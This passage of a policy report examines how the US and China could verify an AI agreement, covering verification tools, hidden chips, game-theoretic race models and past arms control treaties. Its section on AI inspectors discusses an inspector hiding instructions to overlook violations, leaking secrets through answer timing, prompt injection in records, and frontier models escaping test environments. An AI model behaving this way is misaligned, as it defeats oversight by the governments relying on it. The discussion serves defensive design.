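But secrecy may be worth much more than that. Daley assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If one does, the leader has no reason to warn its rival. The threshold will also become outdated, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, and reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computation after training. A developer might split a training run between several companies or countries to keep each part below the threshold.

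### Inspectors, proofs and power meters

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of checking claims about AI into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, oversight depends on people with access, proofs depend on evidence that an outsider can recompute or check mathematically, and infrastructure means the chips, cables and buildings that AI runs on. The paper describes the three approaches as complementary and their mechanisms as varying in maturity.

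*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments could introduce in about a year. These would establish whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether their users are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. US officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for American export controls, but think they could also help to monitor an international agreement.

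The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Proofs are meant to provide this information.

The simplest kind of check is to repeat some of the work. A developer divides the record of a training run into segments and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the segment. The inspectors later rerun segments chosen at random. If the developer has falsified 5% of the segments, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). If the run has 10,000 equal segments, repeating 60 takes 0.6% of the original computation.

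The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot of this method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The same computation can give slightly different results each time, so the inspectors need a way to tell harmless variation from fraud.

A related technique, confidential computing, makes it possible to verify what a chip ran without revealing the data. Some recent Nvidia chips support it. The Oxford group thinks it can be used today, on a limited scale, for computations that aren't very sensitive, but that the most sensitive work will need serious investment in data centre security.

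Chinese researchers are interested in proofs too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. The paper doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but support for the idea in both countries is useful.

Inspectors can check declared work by repeating it, but to show that a data centre did nothing else, they need to account for everything its machines did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data entering and leaving a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would suit the United States and China, since each would suspect the other's chips.

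Measuring electricity is another way to look for undeclared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a prototype that compares the current supplied to a chip with a reference recording of the declared work. The prototype flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was doing prohibited training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

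At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these, because a real training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. A corrupt reference recording is a bigger worry, because it can make the check fail without anyone noticing. A developer that slipped prohibited work into the recording might be able to continue that work unseen.

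These results are impressive for a prototype, but a government trying to cheat would have far more time and money than the researchers. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a tougher test. It has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment and invited a government-funded team to attack it, according to Amodo. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which is important because Lucid and Amodo both have an interest in the tools looking good.

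David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, surveys this work in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Governments could agree to a pause before the tools are ready, but it would stop ordinary uses of AI as well as dangerous ones, and few governments would accept that except in an emergency.

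### Hidden chips

All of these checks work only on chips the inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on facilities already being monitored than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could, in the worst case, halt production. They also think known facilities are manageable, since inspectors could cut the power to a whole site.

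Chips already in circulation are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. It looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely do better. But the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to an owner would be more than enough for a secret project.

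Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a hidden facility with 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations and 29 days to perform 10^25. If an agreement set its threshold at 10^26 operations, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would therefore have most of a year to find the facility. They would have about a month if better algorithms forced the countries to lower the threshold to 10^25.

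### Chips that enforce the rules

Governments could also build restrictions into the chips themselves. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes several of these "hardware-enabled mechanisms". The proposed Chip Security Act would require advanced American chips to have a way of verifying their location, to prevent smuggling. A 2024 RAND Corporation report described chips that need a licence to operate, and others with network restrictions that stop anyone from combining them into large clusters. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches.

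A licence could authorise a chip to perform a set amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until it received another licence. A developer that broke the agreement could use up its current licence but would not get a new one. In the race game, this reduces the payoff from cheating, which is otherwise 4. If it falls below 3, the agreement holds even without a penalty.

It is hard to decide who should issue the licences. China would be very unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that the United States could switch off. If a joint body had to approve every licence, either country could halt the other's AI industry by refusing to vote. Automatic renewal would be less threatening, but the countries would again have to agree that a breach had happened before renewal stopped. Restrictions on clustering avoid some of these problems because they need no regular decisions and leave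 the chips useful for smaller jobs.

Most chips already in use lack these features, and a state with physical possession of a chip has years to try to defeat them. Chip-based enforcement therefore seems more promising for an agreement in the 2030s than for one next year.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Information that proves a country is complying can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

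In one model, a state could arm in secret and another wants to stop it. A deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If monitoring could never reveal too much, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

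The race game can show how the requirements conflict. Let a be the share of a country's data centres that inspectors may enter, suppose that they catch a cheat with probability a, and set L at 2. Deterrence then requires a to be at least 0.5. Suppose the inspectors also learn secrets that would be worth 3a to their own country in an open race. If that country abandons the deal, it gets 1 from the race plus 3a. It will stay only if this total is no more than 3, so a can be at most 0.67. Any level of access between 0.5 and 0.67 meets both requirements. If the secrets are worth 5a instead, the upper limit falls to 0.4 and no level works.

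Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's examples. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could never be sure that the programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003. The great powers between the world wars had more success limiting large warships, which they could count by espionage without inspecting shipyards.

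*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies to find when the trade-off is worst. It considers how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy.

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: inspections risk exposing other secrets, but states need fewer of them |
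| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states need intensive inspections but can often accept them | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Frontier AI is close to the dead zone. A large data centre is easy to see, but its chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence, and inspectors checking the training might learn about the other work. Tools that distinguish prohibited training from other work, like the current monitor, could move AI towards the upper row of the table. But AI still wouldn't be a niche technology, so inspections could still expose other secrets.

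### Three tests of a monitoring technology

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes three tests of whether a new technology makes agreements more likely.

The easiest test to apply to a method of checking compliance is whether it works without the other country's consent. Satellites can photograph data centres whether or not there is a treaty, so an agreement that relies only on satellites exposes no new secrets. As methods that need no consent improve, countries can agree to limit more things. For AI, satellites can support an agreement about the number or size of large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing.

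If a tool needs the inspected country's consent, that country will want proof that the tool collects only what the agreement allows. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. A meter that records only total power use once an hour would meet this requirement better than a camera. But to provide this proof, the inspecting country may have to reveal how its equipment works, which it may prefer to keep secret.

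A technology can make it easier for countries to hide what they are doing. More efficient algorithms do this for AI, because they let a smaller facility do the same work. When hiding is easier, an agreement needs more intrusive inspections, which expose more secrets.

### When better monitoring prevents a deal

AI does badly on the last two tests when countries use it to analyse monitoring data. It could detect more cheating, but it could also infer secrets from records that look harmless. For example, Daley says a series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a lab runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The data will still exist in five years, when better AI may be able to infer more from them.

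In the worked example, inspectors with access a caught a cheat with probability a, and both sides would accept access between 0.5 and 0.67. Suppose AI analysis raises the chance of detection to 1.25a. Access of 0.4 is then enough to deter cheating, which should make a deal easier. But if the same analysis also doubles the value of the secrets from 3a to 6a, the inspecting country will keep the deal only if access is at most 0.33. Since deterrence requires at least 0.4, no level of access works and the deal is impossible.

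Domestic politics can make this worse. A country that fears espionage restricts inspectors, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country use those doubts to demand more inspections, and the inspected country then fears espionage even more. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which she found that technical evidence alone never settled how much monitoring was adequate. Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics less weight. They think opponents win only because the trade-off stops governments from accepting inspections that would satisfy those opponents.

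Under both explanations, the practical remedy is to limit what inspections reveal. Daley wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced how much information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. He also recommends that experts from both countries jointly test possible ways of cheating before negotiations begin. An opponent could then no longer describe every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw.

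Better verification technology should help, but false findings and private monitoring could make agreement harder, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI. If only one country can see the evidence, the other may reasonably suspect that an accusation is false.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Even information without military secrets could be dangerous in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

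When two teams each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster and μ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk of disaster is then 0.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. Weak teams take more risks because they can't win otherwise. The winner's capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

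If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. A team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, because if it were more careful, its rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. It then has an 80% risk of disaster. A team that is more than 1 ahead can be completely safe. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, about 42%.

This result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes that assumption and finds that public information leads teams to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners if they discover they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Otherwise, the reduction in competition outweighs the corner-cutting,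 and public information reduces the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published version of the model, applies the same reasoning to states.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how reliable monitoring can calm the leader in an AI race. If monitoring shows that a rival can't build AGI for a long time, the leader has no need to deploy early and can take the time to make its system safe. But the rival also learns that it is behind, and in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, falling behind drove people to choose unsafe development.

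American and Chinese developers are now fairly close, so these models of the race are a reason to be careful about what monitoring reveals. An inspector could report that a company had trained nothing above the limit without saying how good its AI models were. This would give an agreement the monitoring it needs while revealing little about who is ahead. Under Daley's duty to declare training runs, however, the rival would learn from each declaration that a larger model is coming. That duty suits a race in which small leads don't decide the outcome, but in any other race it could make both countries hurry.

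### Trusting an AI inspector

An AI inspector has one advantage over a human one because operators can erase its memory of what it has seen. Amodo is working on memory wipes and lists proof of secure erasure among the technologies that some verification schemes need.

If an American company built an AI inspector, China would worry that it had a hidden instruction to overlook American violations or pass on Chinese secrets, and nobody can yet examine a large model well enough to rule this out. The inspected company might also hide a prompt injection in its records. Frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their own companies' test environments this year, which is another reason not to rely on one to behave well inside a rival's most secret building.

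It would be safer to design inspections so that a dishonest inspector could do little harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme in which simple, single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres collect evidence. A separate data centre, verified by both countries, analyses the evidence without exposing the private data. An AI inspector could work there with no other connection to the outside world.

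The inspector's reports would also have to be very short. A yes or no can carry at most one bit. If the inspector answered one such question a day, its answers could leak no more than 365 bits a year, even if it were treacherous. That is far too little to steal a model, though it could be enough to reveal the location of a military site. The operators would have to send each answer at a fixed time, because the inspector could otherwise send extra information by answering early or late.

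Each country could also supply its own AI inspector, with human experts investigating whenever the two disagree. If each inspector missed one violation in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. But both would read the same records, so a good forgery might fool them both. AI inspectors therefore can't replace the devices that collect the evidence or the people who search for unrecorded chips.

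### Punishing a great power

No global authority can punish a government that cheats. Coe and Vaynman assume that the other party has to respond alone, for instance by imposing sanctions, building up its own forces, or going to war. Each of these also hurts the government that does it.

The mildest response is to return to the race. Suppose the developers in the race game each get their payoffs every year, and a cheat gets 4 a year until the other side notices. After that both race and get 1. Let q be the probability that the race is still undecided a year later, and d the chance of catching the cheat each year. Keeping the deal pays if

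2qd ≥ 1 − q.

If q is 0.9, monitors need only a 6% chance a year of catching a cheat. If q is 0.5, they need a 50% chance. If q is below one third, even certain detection won't deter cheating, because the race will probably be over before the punishment has any effect. So the threat of a renewed race may be enough to deter cheating in a slow contest between well-matched countries, but it is nearly useless if someone is about to build an AI that decides the race.

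Trade restrictions could be a stronger penalty. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the Eurasia Group writes that, after last year's escalating tariffs and export controls, both governments recognise how much the other can still hurt their economies. Each can therefore impose a large L on the other. It is less certain that either would do so over an ambiguous power-meter reading, since its own companies would lose sales and supplies.

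*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Chip restrictions are an obvious means, but the United States has already imposed many of them, and it can't threaten to take away access that China doesn't have. It would first need to offer China chips, preferably in instalments, so that China would lose the next delivery if it violated the agreement. That would give China a reason to comply, but the threat would end with the final delivery.

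Fudenberg and Koh mention harsher proposals, including one from the AI Futures Project, that outline how the threat of sabotage might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Sabotage could work faster than sanctions, which matters if the race is nearly over. But a country that had misread the evidence or merely wanted an excuse could make the same threat, and any victim of sabotage might retaliate.

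A country that detects cheating may also decide to say nothing. Vaynman cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that governments hesitate to expose violations when doing so would reveal their intelligence methods. A secret source inside a Chinese lab could tell Washington about a forbidden training run, but if Washington can't use the information without losing the source, the violation may go unpunished. Evidence that both countries collect openly can go straight to a joint secretariat without revealing secret methods. If the two governments have already agreed on what counts as a breach, neither has to devise a punishment during a crisis.

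## Past agreements that had good monitoring, political support, or both

Governments were trying to detect and punish cheating on international agreements long before AI. The nuclear test bans are the most useful case because monitoring instruments improved greatly over forty years, while political support changed at a different rate. Other agreements banned biological weapons without inspectors or phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some limited nuclear programmes under close monitoring but still collapsed.

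### Three inspections or seven

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They thought it could identify 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons (about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb) or more.

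All three countries stopped testing that autumn while their diplomats negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the pause held for nearly three years, although nobody built the posts or sent inspectors. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The Soviet government announced that it was resuming tests, so better sensors wouldn't have prevented the pause from ending.

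The talks on a permanent ban were mostly about telling underground tests from earthquakes. In 1958 scientists accepted only one method, which used the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground should first move upwards at every seismic station, while an earthquake should make it move downwards at some of them. But background noise often hid the first movement, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of events that nobody could explain. The table shows how much the two sides changed their positions on the number of visits to Soviet territory each year.

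| | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to mid-1962 | 12–20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Most of these figures come from two histories of the talks, one by Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* and the other by Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The Harvard Crimson reported the final American demand for seven inspections. Kennedy would have considered six or even five, according to Burr and Montford, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

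The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. American research in 1962 suggested that 10 to 15 fairly large events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unexplained. If there were 12 and the Soviet Union secretly added one test, inspectors who visited three of the 13 sites at random would have a 23% chance of picking the right one, and with seven visits they would have a 54% chance. But a new weapon usually takes several tests. If five of 17 events were secret tests, inspectors would have a 68% chance of finding at least one with three visits and a 96% chance with seven.

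Real inspectors could have done better by starting with the most suspicious events, though they would have struggled with tests small enough to be mistaken for minor earthquakes. Three visits clearly had some value, but no seismologist could say whether 68% was enough. Daley calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

Both governments also had objections that no agreement on the number of inspections could have resolved. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of the transparency-security trade-off. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing so that the United States would stay ahead. Richards and Zavales think that Congress would not have supported a comprehensive ban even if the leaders had agreed on a number.

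The negotiators avoided the need for on-site inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Talks in Moscow opened on 15 July 1963 and produced a text in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and did not mention verification because each side could detect such tests with its own instruments.

Radioactive fallout dropped sharply after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made an extensive underground testing programme a condition of their support for the treaty.

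### Better sensors and the same politics

Better seismology arrived within a few years of 1963, so later events come close to showing what it would have achieved that year. In the early 1960s, seismologists noticed that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions do. When the two send equally strong waves through the deep Earth, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large.

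A later study of seismic events of magnitude 4.5 and above found that depth or location was enough to identify 90% of them as earthquakes, and surface waves were enough to classify the other 10%. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963. The comprehensive ban still took almost another thirty years.

There is a case for the opposite view, since some of the early pessimism about detecting nuclear tests was wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. The real number was about zero. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 300, while a government panel thought a factor of ten was more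 realistic. Eisenhower and Kennedy both seem to have wanted a comprehensive test ban, and accurate figures would have undermined some of their opponents' best arguments.

However, accurate figures would not have satisfied the Joint Chiefs, who objected to stopping the tests as well as to the risk of Soviet cheating. A treaty also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and its opponents would probably have found other reasons to refuse.

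A nuclear test ban treaty with about three inspections was probably achievable with the seismology of 1963, if the US government had been more willing and the two sides had agreed on how the inspectors would work. The Soviet Union might have carried out a few small tests undetected, but the treaty would still have prevented most of the 1,500 tests that followed.

### Twenty years of preparation

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design and test an international system for detecting underground explosions. Scientists from more than 50 countries eventually took part, and they all had to agree on every report. They tested the system in worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, exchanging seismic records and practising how to combine them.

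For most of those years, there were no negotiations that could use the system. The political change came from outside it. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes how Soviet leaders in the mid-1980s came to think they needed less secrecy, which helped make them more willing to accept intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990.

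Negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban opened in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Negotiators relied heavily on the experts' results, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. This is an insider's account, since Ringdal was the expert group's scientific secretary throughout, but the treaty's seismic network closely follows the group's design.

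The scientists' work let negotiators use the political opening in under three years, though it did not create that opening. If the scientists had started in 1994, the negotiators would probably have had to choose between a treaty with no tested monitoring system and a delay of many years, during which governments might have lost interest. This is the best historical argument for building verification tools before anyone is ready to sign a treaty. Daley recommends a similar group for AI, but warns that its work can't take two decades.

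### A working network for a treaty that isn't in force

At the end of 2025, 293 of the monitoring system's 321 planned stations were certified, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. Of these, 155 record seismic waves, 11 listen for sound in the oceans, 54 listen for very low-pitched sound in the air, and 73 collect radioactive particles or gases. The organisation has nearly 300 staff and costs about $130 million a year. Its stations detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

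The treaty itself can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. By July 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Nuclear testing has almost stopped anyway. CTBTO (2026) counts tests on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and credits the norm that the treaty created. But the treaty has probably done more to prolong the pause than to cause it, since the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty existed.

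The pause in nuclear testing now looks fragile. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. On 6 February 2026, a senior American official accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denied.

The stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network can reliably identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. Floyd (2026), the head of the organisation, said the data alone were not enough to determine what caused them. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in cases like this, but only once it is in force. The United States, which made the accusation, and China, which it accused, are among the nine countries keeping the treaty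 from entering into force.

A more sensitive monitoring network might settle this one dispute, but it would not persuade any of the nine countries to ratify. If all nine ratified, inspectors could investigate the next suspicious event with their existing equipment.

### A ban on biological weapons with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. Non-aligned countries wanted strict verification, but the negotiators put it off because of Cold War tensions, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

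The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as by far the largest ever and says it lasted at least into the 1990s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

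Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale only when a Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. The United States and Britain formally confronted Moscow in May 1990. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, took the written Soviet denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. According to Alibek's account, quoted in CISSM (2019), Karpov replied that he knew none of it was true.

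Inspectors in the 1970s would have struggled to detect biological weapons programs, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Even if they had had a perfect detector, the Soviet Union would hardly have let them use it in a secret laboratory, since it had refused to allow more than three visits a year to the sites of unexplained earthquakes. If the other countries had insisted on inspections, the Soviet Union would probably have stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention. Its refusal would at least have warned them, but the convention would have lost one of its most important members.

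Detection could also have helped by changing the politics. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up its biological weapons. If Soviet inspectors had been able to visit American laboratories, they might have reported that he meant it. Generals who wanted the weapons might still have found another justification.

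Soviet leaders could have complied without new technology by closing their biological weapons programme, but other countries would still have had no good way to confirm it. Governments spent a decade trying to agree on a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Daley lists commercial secrets, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls among the disputed subjects. The first two would come up again in any inspection of AI companies.

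### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful agreement in this group. The order of events was more complicated than people often suggest when they credit its success to substitutes that industry had already invented.

Chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were easiest to replace in spray cans, because manufacturers could use other propellants, such as hydrocarbons. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community had access to the same propellants but asked only for a 30% cut, so the difference between the two policies was political.

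CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. It resumed the search in 1986, after scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole and negotiations had revived. That year it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and it announced its support for international limits.

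Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and promised to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. The main substitute for CFCs in refrigerators did not go into large-scale production until the early 1990s. Governments therefore committed before the product was ready, but after industry had good reason to think it was possible. As substitutes appeared, governments set stricter targets. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

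Two other provisions brought in countries that might not have joined. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell to them, which made staying out costly. China and India had objected that poorer countries would have to pay for a problem they hadn't caused. In 1990 governments agreed to set up a fund to cover those countries' extra costs, and both China and India joined within about two years. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects.

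Every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors and relies on countries to report their own figures, but anyone can measure the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Monitoring from a distance worked because the gas mixes into the atmosphere and the state itself gained little from a violation.

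If DuPont had found cheap refrigerants in 1980, governments would probably have agreed to strong limits some years earlier, since industry would have had less to lose. But Europe's continued use of CFC sprays suggests that some governments would still have waited for political pressure. Without substitutes, strong political will might have achieved a freeze and an end to CFC sprays, but it is hard to imagine governments giving up refrigeration.

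Of all these cases, the Montreal Protocol best fits Weinberg's idea that a technology can make a social problem easier to solve. The AI equivalent would be a safer kind of system that earned its developer as much as the dangerous kind. Verification tools help countries enforce an agreement, but they don't reduce what countries give up by complying.

### Agreements that ended while the monitoring worked

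In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to roughly 6,100. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had cameras, seals and daily access at the main sites. Iran could delay a requested inspection of an undeclared site for at most 24 days before the other parties could treat the delay as a violation.

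The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal in May 2018. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames Trump's hostility to Barack Obama and a mistaken belief that he could force Iran to accept a better deal. Supporters of the withdrawal would say that the limits expired too soon and did not cover missiles. On either account, more monitoring would not have kept the United States in the deal.

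Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then broke them in stages. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

The deal's punishment mechanism also worked. If Iran violated the terms, other parties could restore UN sanctions, and no one could veto them. Britain, France and Germany began this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Egel and Vaynman praised this mechanism in 2021 because it lets countries punish a violation without leaving the agreement. But the deal contained no comparable penalty for the United States. If the US president had supported the deal, the same monitoring would probably have kept Iran's programme small at least until the limits began to expire.

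New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, and together they conducted 328 before the pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020. Inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the one five-year extension it allowed.

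Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. A sensor that could count warheads from a distance would have helped the United States check Russian numbers after 2023, but New START would still have expired on the same day. If relations had been better, inspectors could have resumed work with methods they had used for years, and a replacement treaty could have copied most of its verification rules from New START.

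Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Monitoring can deter only cheating. In the race game, catching every violation does not stop a country from leaving openly unless it would also lose something by leaving.

Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that governments have to be open to a deal before the design of verification matters. He thinks they mostly aren't now, because nothing comparable to the Cuban missile crisis has shown them how bad failure could be. His argument fits New START well but fits the Group of Scientific Experts less well, since the group designed most of its system before governments wanted it.

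Tense relations do not always prevent an agreement. Egel and Vaynman point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles while the Soviet Union was still violating an earlier treaty on missile defence. Both governments wanted the new treaty enough to deal with the old violation later.

### How far these cases apply to AI

This handful of cases is biased because it includes only those in which governments at least got as far as serious negotiations. If Coe and Vaynman are right about how often secrecy prevents arms control, inadequate tools usually keep talks from beginning, and such cases don't appear in a list like this one. The list therefore probably makes monitoring look less important than it is.

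Tools and politics also affect each other. Governments funded seismology partly because they wanted a nuclear test ban and partly to spy on each other's tests. Guesses about what would have happened if only one had changed are most reliable where something similar did happen, as with the seismology of the late 1960s or European spray cans.

AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. An underground nuclear explosion of a given size in the same rock shook the ground as much in 1996 as in 1958, so seismologists could keep improving their instruments to detect the same signal. But a fixed limit on training computation restricts AI capabilities less each year, because better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of computation.

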